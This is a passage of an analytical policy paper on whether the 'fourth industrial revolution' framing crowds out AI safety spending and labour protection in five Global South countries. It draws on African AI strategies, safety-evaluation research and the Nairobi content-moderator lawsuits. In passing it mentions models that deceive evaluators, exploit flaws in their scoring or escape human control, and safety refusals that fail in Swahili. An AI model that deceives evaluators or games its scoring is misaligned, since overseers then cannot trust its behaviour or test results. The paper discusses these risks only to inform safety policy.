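Nobody can observe the same government both with and without the fourth industrial revolution (4IR) framing, so the evidence has to come from comparing documents. If the framing crowds out safety, documents that use it should give safety fewer pages, less money or weaker legal force than comparable documents that do not. Comparable documents have similar mandates, date from about the same time and come from governments with similar means. South Africa's 2020 commission report and its 2026 draft policy are not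 comparable, because their mandates differed and ChatGPT was released between them.

Most AI strategies strongly emphasise growth, so finding that emphasis in a 4IR document proves little by itself. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) identifies twelve objectives in national strategies and places economic competitiveness and scientific leadership at the centre of the network connecting them. Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 strategies and found leadership in AI as a goal more than twice as often as human rights. A low safety score for a 4IR document therefore means little until someone has also scored strategies that don't use the 4IR framing.

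The framing does not exclude AI safety altogether. The International Science Council (2025) notes that South Africa's 4IR commission called data privacy, algorithmic transparency and ethics essential for building public trust in AI. However, if safety matters because people will not use technology they distrust, a government has reason to label AI systems and protect data, but little reason to reject a dangerous system that is popular.

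AI safety covers two different subjects, and a government can work hard on one while ignoring the other. Proximate safety deals with near-term harms from deployed AI, such as disinformation, bias, surveillance and cybercrime. Structural safety deals with larger risks, such as concentrated power, weakened human oversight and advanced systems that pursue the wrong goals.

### Rival explanations

At least four other explanations could account for the same neglect. For each, the table lists one case from the five countries that fits and one that does not.

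| Explanation | Prediction | Fits | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4IR framing | Safety gets a smaller share of 4IR documents | South Africa's 2020 report, with a page at most on risks | Kenya's strategy, which uses the phrase and lists many risks |
| Scarce resources | Every part of a plan lacks money | Kenya's strategy, which has no costed budget | India's AI mission, which had money and gave safety 0.2% |
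| Distance from frontier developers | Governments say little about advanced models | South Africa's 2026 draft, which left them to later work | India's guidelines, which list loss of control |
| Industry influence | Duties that cost companies money disappear | Brazil's Senate, which made early risk assessments voluntary | Brazil's copyright chapter, which survived |
| Poor fit with existing regulators | Familiar harms get rules and diffuse ones do not | India's takedown rule for synthetic media | Brazil's bill, which has duties for general-purpose models |

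There is good evidence from Africa for the resource explanation. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) scored twenty countries on a twelve-point scale for policy design and delivery. More than half had published or drafted a national strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or monitoring. But a shortage of money should weaken the whole plan, whereas crowding out should reduce safety's share of the money available. India's small allocation for safety looks more like a choice of priorities. India had also dropped most of the 4IR vocabulary by the time it made that allocation, so the framing is not an obvious cause either.

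Some safety work is also cheap. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes thirteen assessments of AI systems, most of them early in development, in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. One system estimates coffee yields in Uganda from photographs users take in the field. The assessors recommended improving the gender balance of its training data and removing farmers' identities before any public release. Such changes cost little at that stage and much more after deployment, so a lack of money is a weaker reason for skipping these assessments than for not testing a frontier model.

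Governments far from AI developers have fewer ways to act on their concerns. A ministry in Jakarta cannot send inspectors to a laboratory in San Francisco, and it may reasonably leave oversight of the most advanced systems to governments that can. Industry influence would work differently, by removing costly duties from a draft that already contained them. Brazil's Senate weakened its AI bill in this way although the bill was framed around rights, so lobbying can reduce protection even when a bill doesn't present AI as an industrial revolution.

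The last explanation is that governments tend to address the risks their existing offices already handle. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) reports that African countries lag in AI legislation but have put considerable effort into laws on data protection and cybersecurity. A patient whose records leak can complain to a data protection authority, which has the staff and powers to respond. No such office handles the risk that a few foreign companies will come to control the software the whole economy runs on. If this explanation is right, the gap should be mainly in structural safety, whereas a framing in which all caution counts as delay should reduce both kinds of safety.

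### Speeches and strategies in Africa

The most direct evidence so far is a July 2026 essay on African governments. It covers 35 speeches and statements, 13 national AI strategies and the African Union's continental strategy. It rates their emphasis on development and safety, and distinguishes proximate from structural safety. Every strategy places high emphasis on development. Safety ratings vary, and structural safety is almost absent. The risks governments do discuss are mostly disinformation, biased algorithms and privacy breaches.

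The essay attributes part of this pattern to the wish to catch up. Once a government has presented AI as a development opportunity, safety can seem secondary or even obstructive. But the essay also gives the regulatory explanation that near-term harms have identifiable victims and fit familiar rules, while structural risks are diffuse and uncertain. It calls the trade-off between innovation and safety largely artificial.

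These results are consistent with crowding out but cannot establish it. The essay did not code the strategies for 4IR language, so its ratings do not separate governments that accepted Schwab's thesis from those that did not. Its measure of development emphasis cannot fill this gap, because that emphasis is high in every strategy and so cannot explain why their safety ratings differ. The regulatory explanation fits the near-absence of structural safety at least as well as crowding out does, and distance from frontier developers would also produce it.

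The ratings also depend on what counts as structural safety. The essay's definition includes technological dependency and concentrated power, so Kenya's strategy deserves some credit for its drafters' worries about "data colonialism" and the disproportionate influence of large technology companies. It would deserve very little if the definition covered only advanced systems that escape human control.

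For South Africa, the choice of document matters just as much. A rating could use either the *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024) or the draft policy of April 2026. The draft would probably earn a higher safety rating, since it added an ethics board and an ombudsperson to the framework's proposals. But according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), a notice in the Government Gazette of 12 June withdrew the draft "in its entirety". The rating would therefore rest either on a framework written before the government had finished working out its policy or on a draft that the government has since withdrawn.

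### Safety tests from elsewhere

We cannot tell from the number of safety provisions whether they would catch the right problems. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* that tests designed in Western settings can miss some of the ways frontier AI could cause severe harm in Africa, a problem they call the portability gap.

Their main concern is with the conditions in which the model is used. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal coverage. Yet in January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. If an AI medical assistant recommended a wrong dose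 once in every 500 answers, a hospital with a pharmacist on each shift would probably catch the mistake. The same model could do far more harm in a clinic where one nurse sees every patient and the connection often fails.

To describe such differences, Ireri and colleagues divide a risk into a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (the weakness that lets it cause harm) and exposure (where the two meet). Their example is the malaria campaign of the 1950s and 1960s, in which the World Health Organization applied much the same eradication strategy everywhere. The strategy succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa. The disease was the same there, but public health systems were too weak to treat existing cases while the money went to spraying.

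They also object to how developers define a catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI set their economic thresholds at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues would instead count a loss of 5% of a country's gross domestic product (GDP), or the death or grave injury of thousands of people. The figures below are from their paper, except for the last row, which applies their 5% threshold.

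| | Kenya | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP | $130 billion | $3.6 trillion |
| Foreign reserves | $10 billion | $175 billion |
| A $200 billion loss as a share of GDP | About 150% | About 6% |
| Loss equal to 5% of GDP | $6.5 billion | $180 billion |

A disaster that cost Kenya $50 billion would ruin the country and still fall below the developers' thresholds. This is a strong argument for adding a threshold relative to GDP, but the fixed thresholds should stay. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so a threshold of 5% of GDP alone would exclude any American loss below about $1.5 trillion.

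Research on language supports part of the argument. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) describes a benchmark for African languages that uses hostile queries from 155 experts in healthcare and other sensitive fields. Tests of 13 models, including seven "guardian" models that screen what other models receive and produce, showed that existing English-centred benchmarks overestimate how safe models are in other languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also acknowledges the problem. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English.

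The argument about infrastructure has less evidence behind it. Ireri and colleagues support it with general statistics and reasoning, not with trials of a model in clinics with reliable and unreliable electricity. Such a trial would be the obvious next step.

They do not extend the argument to misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions. Developers everywhere train models with the same mathematics and similar designs, so a model that learns to exploit a flaw in its scoring will do so in Lagos as well as in London. Use in Africa may expose a fault that tests elsewhere missed, because some languages and situations there were rare in the model's training, but the fault is not specific to Africa. An African government can therefore rely more on foreign research on misalignment than on foreign tests of a medical assistant. This gives it a defensible reason to put local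 deployment first, though not to ignore advanced systems.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Ireri and colleagues estimate that a project needing 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that developers charge for, could cost $6,000 a month before accounting for input tokens, troubleshooting or the number of models tested. But at their minimum price of $10 per million output tokens, 50 million would cost $500 a month, or $6,000 a year, so they may have given an annual cost as a monthly one. Equipment to run the largest open models costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more on the refurbished market. A national government could afford these sums, though a university department would struggle to. Specialists are probably scarcer than money, and Ireri and colleagues suggest pairing foreign experts on AI capabilities with African experts on health, conflict and infrastructure.

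### Whose safety agenda is imported?

Some critics think it is the attention to extreme risks that crowds out local harms. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks concern what a system can do, such as deceive its evaluators or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when particular institutions use the system. For example, a credit-scoring system may quietly exclude informal workers, or an automated welfare system may offer no appeal. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause these harms.

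Liz Orembo sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, so her view could affect what the government does. She calls the concerns about frontier models legitimate, but objects that they dominate international testing and that the usual remedies assume working courts, strong regulators and a press able to expose failures. A transparency report does little for someone who has no court or regulator to take it to. The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) reports that a researcher named Segun similarly cautioned against copying the European Union's AI Act without adapting it, since a law that nobody enforces can give an illusion of protection.

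In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) go further and argue that AI safety has drawn political attention away from harms that people, especially Black people, already suffer. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics. Direct harm to society came up in 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

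This is another crowding-out claim and needs the same kind of proof. Safety research could have grown without taking anything from ethics, because the number of papers accepted each year almost tripled. Part of the contrast also comes from the method, which put each paper into a single category. The definition of ethics included discrimination and other harms to people and groups, while the definition of safety centred on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk. A paper on racial bias would usually count as ethics for that reason alone. Still, the figures show that the two fields study different things, and that researchers who call their subject safety seldom study race.

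It is hard to argue that extreme risks have displaced local ones such as bias and privacy in African policy, because structural safety hardly appears in the strategies. The displacement could still happen abroad, when international bodies choose what to test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that African researchers often supplied data, languages and test questions, while outside institutions controlled the computing and the overall framework. Projects in which Africans led the design but didn't control the infrastructure were at most partially independent. A government that relies on others to run its tests also has to accept their priorities.

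African researchers have also made the case for taking advanced AI seriously. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that such systems would worsen problems these countries already have. Companies in rich countries could automate the telephone and computer work they now send abroad. Armed groups could fight more destructively, and repressive governments could become harder to remove. Abungu and colleagues also warn of manipulation, cultural subordination and systems that do not share human values. Much of this rests on forecasts, but the forecast that AI would match people at valuable work looks much less speculative in late 2026 than it did two years earlier.

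On this view, the two agendas complement each other, and several definitions of safety now combine them. A summary of *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* groups cybercrime and deepfakes with unreliable models, lost outsourcing jobs and electronic waste. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds against sharply separating catastrophic risks from other risks. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that safety in the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness.

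The two agendas overlap most in language testing. If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin in English but complies in Swahili, the gap endangers people everywhere, and the team that finds it can use many of the same tools to check medical advice in Swahili. The agendas diverge over slow harms. Ireri and colleagues count a risk as severe only if the harm is sudden and would not have happened without frontier AI. Their definition would leave out 1,000 deaths spread over a decade, along with most of the gradual exclusion that worries Orembo. An office with five specialists would sometimes have to choose between the two agendas, even if both deserve attention.

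To decide which agenda deserves more attention, a Kenyan official would do better to ask how likely each harm is in Kenya, how bad it would be and whether Kenya can do anything about it than to ask whether either agenda is imported. African researchers wrote much of the work on both sides, sometimes with foreign money. For example, British and Canadian public bodies supported one contributor to the Ireri paper.

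### A study that could separate framing from resources

Faveri and Bhasin's method is a good starting point, but a study of crowding out would also have to include digital and industrial plans, where 4IR language is common, and use finer scores than present or absent.

One team would score each document's framing from the passages that describe the problem and the remedy. A document would score highly only if it presented lateness as the problem and faster adoption as the answer, whether or not it used the phrase "fourth industrial revolution". A second team, unaware of those scores, would record the pages, money and binding rules devoted to proximate safety and to structural safety. The researchers would then compare documents from similar years, allowing for national income, the size of the AI budget, the number of specialists, the presence of a frontier developer, corporate involvement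 in the drafting and the strength of existing regulators.

The most useful outcome to measure would be the share of a government's AI budget that goes to safety. Suppose two governments each have an AI budget of $100 million, and the one that uses the framing spends $1 million on safety while the other spends $5 million. The size of their budgets cannot explain the difference. A third government that spends $500,000 of a $10 million budget on safety spends less than either, but the same share as the second, so its small total reflects a lack of money rather than a lower priority.

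Even this comparison would not settle whether the framing crowds out safety, because governments that care little about safety may be more likely to adopt the framing. Comparing successive plans from the same country would help, since its courts, languages and income change slowly. But a new minister could change both the wording and the priorities at once, so the researchers would also want early drafts, to see whether safety provisions disappeared after the language of revolution was added.

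An experiment could remove the doubt about who chooses the framing. Researchers would ask officials to divide an imaginary AI budget among adoption, training and safety testing. Half would first read a warning that the country might miss the fourth industrial revolution, and the other half a neutral introduction of the same length. Within each half, researchers would randomly assign each official a large or small budget. If the warning lowered the share for testing at both budget levels, that would be evidence of crowding out. If only the size of the budget changed that share, scarcity would be the better explanation.

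The experiment would need about 280 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect from the warning, assuming officials' answers typically varied by 15 percentage points around the average. Recruiting that many officials would be difficult in one country but feasible across several. Because participants would be allocating imaginary money without pressure from ministers or companies, the experiment could show that the framing changes judgements, but not how often it changes real budgets.

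## Does the framing crowd out labour protection?

The fourth industrial revolution (4IR) framing favours diagnosing job losses as a skills problem, because it presents the technology as inevitable and leaves workers to adapt. Suppose a bank closes a branch because its customers now use an app. If the cashiers' problem is that they lack the skills for the bank's new jobs, the remedy is a training course. But if the bank alone decided who would gain from the app, and that is the problem, the remedy might be bargaining rights, job security or income support.

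Labour researchers make a related criticism in The Conversation. They quote the Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola, who thinks the idea of 4IR is seductive because it is "apolitical" and lets people discuss progress without discussing power. The researchers add that the framing makes the present terms of innovation look inevitable, including the terms on which digital platforms hire people.

The preference for training also appears outside 4IR documents. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, from the United Nations' trade and development body (UNCTAD, 2025), calls for a "worker-centric approach" to AI. But its case studies of national policy are grouped into overall strategies, infrastructure, data and reskilling, with no separate group for labour law.

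Skills shortages are also real. Most of the South African pupils in the commission's figures could not understand what they read, and better teaching would help them however governments frame AI. Training and labour rights are compatible, since a law can require an employer to retrain its staff and negotiate with their union. So the useful test of crowding out is whether governments that paid for training also strengthened workers' legal position, left it unchanged or weakened it.

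### Training programmes and their results

India's main skills scheme, Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana, began in 2015. Officials reported that about two in five people certified after short courses in its first three phases found placements. Some of them would have found work anyway, so the scheme's effect was probably smaller. The government stopped tracking placements in the fourth phase, which makes the newer courses harder to judge.

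The evidence from Brazil is better. World Bank economists studied Pronatec, a large vocational programme, and found in 2017 that courses that companies had requested raised later employment by about 8%, while other courses had no clear effect. Training therefore seems to work best when an employer already wants to hire, which seriously limits its usefulness in a country with few vacancies.

Officials had labelled Indonesia's Kartu Prakerja ("pre-employment card") as training, but the government turned it partly into emergency aid when it opened in April 2020, as the pandemic hit. Each participant received Rp3.55 million (about $240), of which Rp2.4 million was income support paid in cash and Rp1 million was for courses.

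In South Africa, employers have paid a skills levy of 1% of payroll since 2000, long before Schwab's book. In Kenya, the government's Ajira programme has trained young people for online work since 2016. Such training can succeed and still leave people in jobs with low pay and little protection, and many of Nairobi's data workers say they had jobs like this.

### Platform work and redundancy

India put four labour codes into force in November 2025, replacing 29 older laws. They extend minimum wages to all employees and require employers to issue letters of appointment. They also recognise gig and platform workers in national law for the first time. Companies such as Uber must contribute 1% to 2% of their turnover to a social security fund for these workers, capped at 5% of what the companies pay them. The codes do not give platform workers a minimum wage or a right to bargain collectively.

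The codes also make dismissal easier. Factories with 100 or more workers used to need government permission to make people redundant, but the threshold is now 300. A factory with 200 workers can now replace half of them with machines without permission. For each worker it dismisses, the employer has to pay 15 days' wages into a reskilling fund, which passes the money to the worker. Parliament reduced job security and offered a small sum for retraining in the same code, which is close to what one would expect if the framing crowds out labour protection.

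Karnataka, the state that includes Bengaluru, went further for platform workers in 2025. Its law requires platforms to explain to workers how automated systems affect their work, and to give 14 days' notice before terminating them. Brazil's AI bill would give workers similar rights to an explanation, but it is still in Congress.

The other four countries also have a mixed record.

| Country | Platform work | Redundancy |
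|---|---|---|
| Brazil | A 2024 government bill offered drivers minimum pay and pension cover, but it stalled | A 2017 reform let companies carry out mass dismissals without union agreement; the Supreme Court later required them to involve the union first |
| Indonesia | Drivers count as "partners"; a 2025 circular asked platforms to pay them a holiday bonus | A 2020 law cut maximum severance pay and created unemployment insurance |
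| Kenya | A cap on the commission that ride-hailing companies take | Notice, severance pay and a recent court ruling on proof |
| South Africa | A court ruled in 2018 that Uber's local company did not employ its drivers | Employers must consult before dismissing staff for technological reasons |

Kenya's cap on ride-hailing commissions shows how much organised workers can win, and how hard those gains are to enforce. *Kenya*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies corporate power, reports that Uber took 25% of each fare and Bolt 20% when the transport regulator proposed a limit of 15%. The two rivals lobbied together, warning that the cap would eliminate tens of thousands of economic opportunities. The final limit, set in 2022, was 18%. On a fare of 1,000 shillings, an Uber driver should keep 70 shillings more than before. In November 2025, however, the transport workers' union announced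 plans to sue both companies for allegedly charging more than the law allows.

Kenyan courts have also tightened the rules on redundancy. An employer must prove that a job has become unnecessary before dismissing the person who does it, according to Techweez's *Labor Court Sets Tougher Bar for Firing Workers as Redundant* (2026). This could help someone whose employer blames AI for a dismissal but still needs the work done.

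### South African unions and Nedlac

In 2019 Standard Bank, one of South Africa's largest banks, announced that it would close 91 branches, affecting about 1,200 jobs. Sasbo, the finance workers' union, planned a national strike that September with the support of Cosatu, the country's largest union federation. Sasbo complained that the banks were cutting jobs without doing enough to retrain the affected workers, though it did not object to digital banking itself. The union saw retraining as an employer's obligation to its staff, not as a substitute for job security.

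The Labour Court stopped the strike before it began. South African unions can call a protest over social and economic policy only after notifying Nedlac, the statutory forum where government, business, labour and community groups negotiate. Business Unity South Africa, an employers' body, argued that the unions had not followed this procedure, and the court agreed. Nedlac gives unions a formal place in policy, but employers used its rules to prevent a strike over automation.

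Labour law had covered technological change since 1995, more than twenty years before the commission met. An employer that wants to dismiss people for technological reasons must first consult them or their union about alternatives, and must pay those it dismisses at least one week's wages for each year of service. Draft amendments negotiated at Nedlac since 2022 would double that minimum and extend some protection to people in irregular work. But they would also make it easier to dismiss new employees, which unions have resisted.

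Employers argue that easier dismissal would help growth. South Africa's official unemployment rate was above 30% in 2025, with about 8 million people looking for work. A small company may not hire an untested school leaver if it expects a long dispute when the job doesn't work out. Higher severance pay helps cashiers at Standard Bank but doesn't help someone who has never had a job. Faster growth could help that person more, and it also strengthens the position of existing workers because they can leave a bad employer.

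This is a good reason to be careful about rules that make hiring risky, but a weaker objection to paying overtime or treating psychological injuries, which matter whether or not jobs are scarce. Growth doesn't guarantee protection either. India's economy has grown much faster than South Africa's, yet most Indian workers are still in informal jobs that labour law barely covers.

South Africa also provides income support outside its 4IR plans, through a monthly grant for unemployed adults that it introduced during the pandemic and has kept since. In 2025 the grant was R370, less than half of the official food poverty line. The 4IR framing evidently did not stop the government from creating the grant, though the amount is too small to replace a wage.

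### Data work in Nairobi

Some of the workers who moderate social media and label data for AI systems have already tested labour law in court. Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, employed them in Nairobi for American clients. Facebook hired Sama in 2019 to moderate content from eastern and southern Africa, according to DW's *Kenya*. The moderators reviewed posts that users had reported and decided which to remove. Other Sama employees labelled data for AI developers.

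*Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour under one labelling contract, while the labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2, at most 16% of that rate. The rate also had to cover offices, managers and tax, so the gap was not all profit. The labellers did the most distressing part of the work, reading descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture and tagging them by type so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT.

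Daniel Motaung came from South Africa in 2019 to work as a Facebook moderator. *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, sets out his claims. He alleges that job advertisements used terms such as "call centre agents" and did not warn applicants about what they would see. The Centre reports that posts he reviewed showed beheadings and child abuse, and that he says he earned about $2.20 an hour. He was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression. Sama dismissed him soon after he tried to form a union. The company says it did so because he had bullied and coerced colleagues, and it calls his allegations inaccurate.

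His case is one of many. In medical reports filed with the court in December 2024, a psychiatrist at Nairobi's Kenyatta National Hospital diagnosed more than 140 former moderators with PTSD. All of them were taking legal action, and there was no comparison group of other workers, so the reports cannot show what share of moderators the job harms. But so many diagnoses from one workplace are unlikely to be a coincidence.

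Meta argued that it was not registered in Kenya and had never employed the moderators. The moderators' lawyers replied that Sama acted as Meta's agent. Sama's staff used Facebook's internal systems, and Meta's software tracked their screen time and movements during working hours. The main events in the two cases are below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | Motaung sues Sama and Meta |
| February 2023 | The labour court rules that he can sue Meta in Kenya |
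| March 2023 | 183 moderators sue over mass dismissal and alleged blacklisting |
| June 2023 | A judge orders Meta and Sama to keep the moderators' jobs and pay in place until a full hearing |
| September 2024 | The Court of Appeal dismisses Meta's appeals in both cases |
| February 2026 | The labour court postpones its next rulings in both cases |

The June 2023 order went furthest. The judge treated Meta as the moderators' true employer, partly because they worked in its software, and found no good reason for the redundancies. According to Foxglove (2023), a British legal group that supports the claimants, he also barred Meta from blacklisting them with its new contractor, Majorel. But the order was interim. The moderators said they did not receive the pay it required, and a different judge later found that Meta and its contractors were not in contempt.

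The appeal ruling settled only whether Kenyan courts could hear the cases. More than four years after Motaung sued, no court has finally decided whether either company broke the law. The 185 claimants in the group case want $1.6 billion, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*, or about $8.6 million each. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that thirty other former moderators have sued for Sh3.6 billion. That is about $930,000 each. These sums are demands and a poor guide to what a court might award.

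### Organising, and moving the work

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that in May 2023 more than 150 moderators who worked for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed a union with help from Kenya's Communications Workers' Union. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes how they demanded that technology companies reckon with the harm the work does to people. Data labellers have their own association. Kenyan law may now help these workers more, since a court has ruled that outsourced workers can join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*).

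But unions can do little if the client takes its contract elsewhere. SOMO reports that Meta's moderation work moved from Kenya to Ghana after the first lawsuits. In April 2026 Sama announced it would dismiss 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended another contract, which covered moderation and data annotation (Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026)). The redundancy law entitled them to notice and severance pay but did not oblige Meta to renew the contract.

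The courts' reasoning may add to the incentive to leave. In a separate case about hate speech during Ethiopia's civil war, the High Court accepted jurisdiction over Meta because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the claimants sued (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). A company that wants to avoid Kenyan courts could decide not to have reviewers there. A common standard across African countries would weaken this incentive, because moving from Nairobi to Accra would no longer lower a company's legal risk.

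### The bill on outsourcing

Two months after Meta lost its appeals, the Senate majority leader, Aaron Cheruiyot, introduced the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024. SOMO reports that Clause 10 would make an outsourcing company responsible for any claim its employees brought over their contracts. The company could not defend itself by saying that someone else had benefited from the work.

TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presented the bill as a response to scrutiny of working conditions. This reading has some merit, because a worker would always have a local company to sue. But *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown* (Mutura, 2025) reports that 35 technology workers challenged the bill in court, arguing that the clause makes the local company solely liable and shields the foreign client that controls the work.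 Making the local company liable does not by itself give the client immunity, though it would help Meta argue that the law names another company as the responsible employer.

The bill's origins support the workers' suspicions. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that when Sama faced the lawsuits, it took the problem to President William Ruto. In December 2024 Ruto told a public meeting that Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda. He assured Sama's representative that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter", and spoke as if the law had already changed. Cheruiyot said the industry had asked for the amendment and could one day employ millions. Meta denies lobbying for the amendment.

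The Senate passed the bill, but it still needed the National Assembly's approval. In June 2026 the High Court dismissed the workers' petition as premature because the bill was not yet law. The National Assembly was due to resume debate on 28 July (Kipruto, 2026, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*), but the bill had apparently not become law by early December. If it passes, the existing lawsuits may well continue, since new laws do not usually cancel old claims, but future workers could find it harder to bring claims against the client.

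Supporters present the same clause as modernisation. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, said it would recognise remote workers as employees even if they lack an appointment letter or a physical workplace, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Recognition would help people whom platforms call independent contractors, but a worker without a written contract may struggle to prove what the employer promised. Frida Mwangi, chair of the Kenya Union of Gig Workers, called the bill good overall but said it overlooked people attached to outsourcing firms.

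*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Oversight Lab, which supports the workers' legal challenges, called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. One direct remedy would be to make the client and the contractor jointly liable. Workers could then claim from either, and the companies could settle between themselves who pays.

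### Exposure and measured employment

Estimates of AI's effect on jobs mostly measure exposure, a forecast of which tasks AI could change, rather than how many people have jobs. A translator may be highly exposed and still fully employed, or may lose work for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a client's bankruptcy.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) and NASK, a Polish research institute, produce the most widely used exposure index. In 2025 they scored nearly 30,000 work tasks by how far generative AI could perform them, then combined the scores by occupation. They found that one in four workers worldwide were in an occupation with some exposure, but only 3.3% were in the most exposed group. The exposed share ranged from 11% in low-income countries to 34% in high-income ones, where more people work in offices. UNCTAD similarly finds that rich countries are more exposed to automation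 by AI but also have more jobs in which AI could assist people.

The estimates for the five countries vary widely in what they cover. LCA, a Brazilian consultancy, applied the ILO's method to Brazil in 2025. India's figures come from NITI Aayog's 2025 report on jobs in the AI economy, and Indonesia's come from a regional World Bank study. Two research firms, Caribou and Genesis Analytics, studied African outsourcing, which matters to both Kenya and South Africa.

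| Country | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | About 31 million workers exposed, 5.5 million of them highly | Tasks in each occupation |
| India | Technology services jobs fall from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031, or up to 4 million new jobs appear | Two scenarios for one sector |
| Indonesia | AI could complement about 10% of jobs in East Asia and the Pacific | Regional average |
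| Kenya and South Africa | AI could automate 40% of outsourcing tasks by 2030 | Tasks in one industry across Africa |

These numbers cannot be ranked against one another, because estimates vary with the method even for a single country. The International Monetary Fund put 41% of Brazilian workers in highly exposed occupations in 2024, while LCA's figure of 5.5 million is about 5%. The Fund counted occupations that AI could help as well as those it could replace.

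Measured employment has so far changed much less than the exposure figures might suggest. Brazil's unemployment rate fell in 2025 to its lowest level since the current series began in 2012. In India, the think tank ICRIER surveyed about 650 technology companies with support from OpenAI and found slower entry-level hiring but no mass layoffs. Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest technology employer, announced about 12,000 job cuts in 2025, or 2% of its staff, but attributed them mainly to a skills mismatch. The Sama redundancies followed the loss of a client, so they are not evidence that AI had replaced the workers.

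National employment totals could hide losses among young office workers, and ordinary labour surveys do not record whether someone lost a job because of AI. A better study would compare occupations exposed to AI with similar but less exposed ones, before and after companies adopted it. It would also need to follow people into informal work, because someone who loses a call centre job in Johannesburg and starts selling food still counts as employed, though perhaps on half the income.

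### Neglect before 2016

Weak labour protection mostly predates the 4IR framing. Brazil's 1988 constitution promised workers protection from automation "in the form of the law", but in 2022 the prosecutor-general asked the Supreme Court to declare that Congress had never passed such a law. In 2014, the Indian state of Rajasthan raised the size at which firms need government permission for redundancies from 100 workers to 300, two years before Schwab's book and six years before Parliament adopted the same threshold.

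More recent changes also have other explanations. Indonesia's government defended its 2020 labour reforms as a way to attract investors, and Kenya's leaders say the same of the outsourcing bill. Kenya has not turned against labour protection in general. In November 2026 Ruto signed a law that requires employers to provide breastfeeding breaks and private rooms for mothers, allAfrica reported. The government is probably limiting claims against foreign clients in response to the threat that those clients will leave.

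The framing more plausibly helps make retraining the default answer. In South Africa, the commission called for guaranteed hours and stronger collective representation in its long report, but its eight recommendations kept retraining and omitted both proposals. This is the clearest sign of crowding out in the five countries, although the commission's mandate, which mentioned skills but not workers' rights, could also explain the omission.

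## The five states in international AI forums

A government that cannot build frontier models can still try to shape international rules for them. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa have all had chances to do so since 2023. A state has a voice in a forum if it can formally speak or vote there, but it has influence only if it changes the outcome, for instance by adding a clause or securing money. A list of signatories is good evidence of which states had a voice, but weak evidence of which had influence.

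| Forum | How a state gets in | What members can do | Which of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | The host invites it | Negotiate and endorse a non-binding declaration | All five at least once |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Through an institute or similar office | Share research and run joint tests | Kenya |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN membership | Speak and compare policies | All five |
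| G20 | Fixed membership | Negotiate a declaration; chair in rotation | Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa |
| BRICS | Existing members invite it | Negotiate a declaration; chair in rotation | Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa |

None of these forums can stop a company from releasing a model.

### UNCTAD's count of absent countries

UNCTAD reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are party to none of seven major AI governance initiatives. The figure comes from the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of an expert group set up in 2023. The seven initiatives date from 2019 to 2024:

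- the OECD's AI principles
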